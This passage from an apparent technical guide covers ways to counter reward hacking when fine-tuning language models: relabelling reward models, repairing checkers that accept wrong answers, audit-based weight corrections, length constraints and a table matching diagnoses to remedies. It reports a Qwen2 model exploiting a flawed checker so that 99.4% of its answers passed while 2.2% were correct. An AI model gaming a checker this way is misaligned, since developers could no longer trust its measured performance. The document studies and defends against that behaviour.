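Suppose the new labels correct C's score from 2 to −1. Retraining from the original reference at β = 0.5 gives B a probability of 0.75 and C less than 0.001. The mean gold reward rises from 0.47 to 0.75, and the divergence falls from 0.69 to 0.46 nats.

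The new labels have to come from people or from a judge that doesn't make the same mistake, and the retrained model's scores need normalising again.

With verifiable rewards, the equivalent is to repair the checker, and some repairs help much more than others. Li and colleagues had a checker accept two wrong answers to every multiplication problem, one shared by all the problems and one unique to each. Removing the shared answer eliminated as many errors as removing all the unique ones, but accuracy ended up 8 points higher than with the other repair at one learning rate and 38 points higher at a larger one. Errors that the model repeats across many problems should therefore be fixed first.

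If the checker can't be fully repaired, a developer can have a person or a slower program check whether some of the accepted responses are correct. Moya and colleagues use these audits to estimate the direction in weight space that makes accepted errors more likely. They remove the component of that direction that lies along the reward gradient, so that the correction doesn't slow the growth in acceptance, and then move the weights in the opposite direction to what remains.

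The test used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The result from partial auditing is more useful, because a developer who could audit everything could use the audits as the reward. The test had accurate audits and a single planted exploit, so real tasks may be harder.

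### Constraining individual reward terms

When the policy exploits one known feature, such as length, a developer can set a limit on it instead of choosing a fixed weight. For example, training can maximise the reward while keeping the mean length at or below 400 tokens. A multiplier λ sets the price per token and changes after each batch:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{mean length} - 400)\big)$$

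If the mean length is 560 tokens and the step size η is 0.00001, λ rises by 0.0016. A response 100 tokens longer than another then loses 0.16 more points. Once the mean drops below 400, λ shrinks towards zero, and the policy gains little or nothing by writing even less. A fixed length penalty would keep rewarding shorter answers.

The same method can set a minimum for correct formatting or a maximum for refusals. A limit on average length still allows some very long responses if others are very short. Laidlaw and colleagues object more broadly that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. Constraints work best when the developer already knows which feature the policy is exploiting.

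### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The table first lists problems you can fix by changing the training run, then those that require changing the reward.

| What the diagnosis shows | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward and held-out quality drop together | Fix the learning rate, critic or probability ratios |
| Reward stalls under a KL penalty while held-out quality is still good | Reset the reference model |
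| Held-out quality peaks and then slowly declines | Return to the best checkpoint, then stop or use a larger β |
| A judge is easy to fool with formatting and no better one is affordable | Add gradient regularisation |
| A few responses have extreme scores | Bound the reward |
| One known feature keeps growing | Constrain that feature |
| The reward model overrates a new kind of response | Label fresh comparisons and retrain it |
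| The checker accepts wrong answers | Repair the most widely repeated errors, then audit a sample |

After correcting the reward, restarting from a checkpoint saved before quality declined is usually better than continuing from the current policy. If the current policy rarely samples good answers, even an accurate reward will rarely reinforce them.
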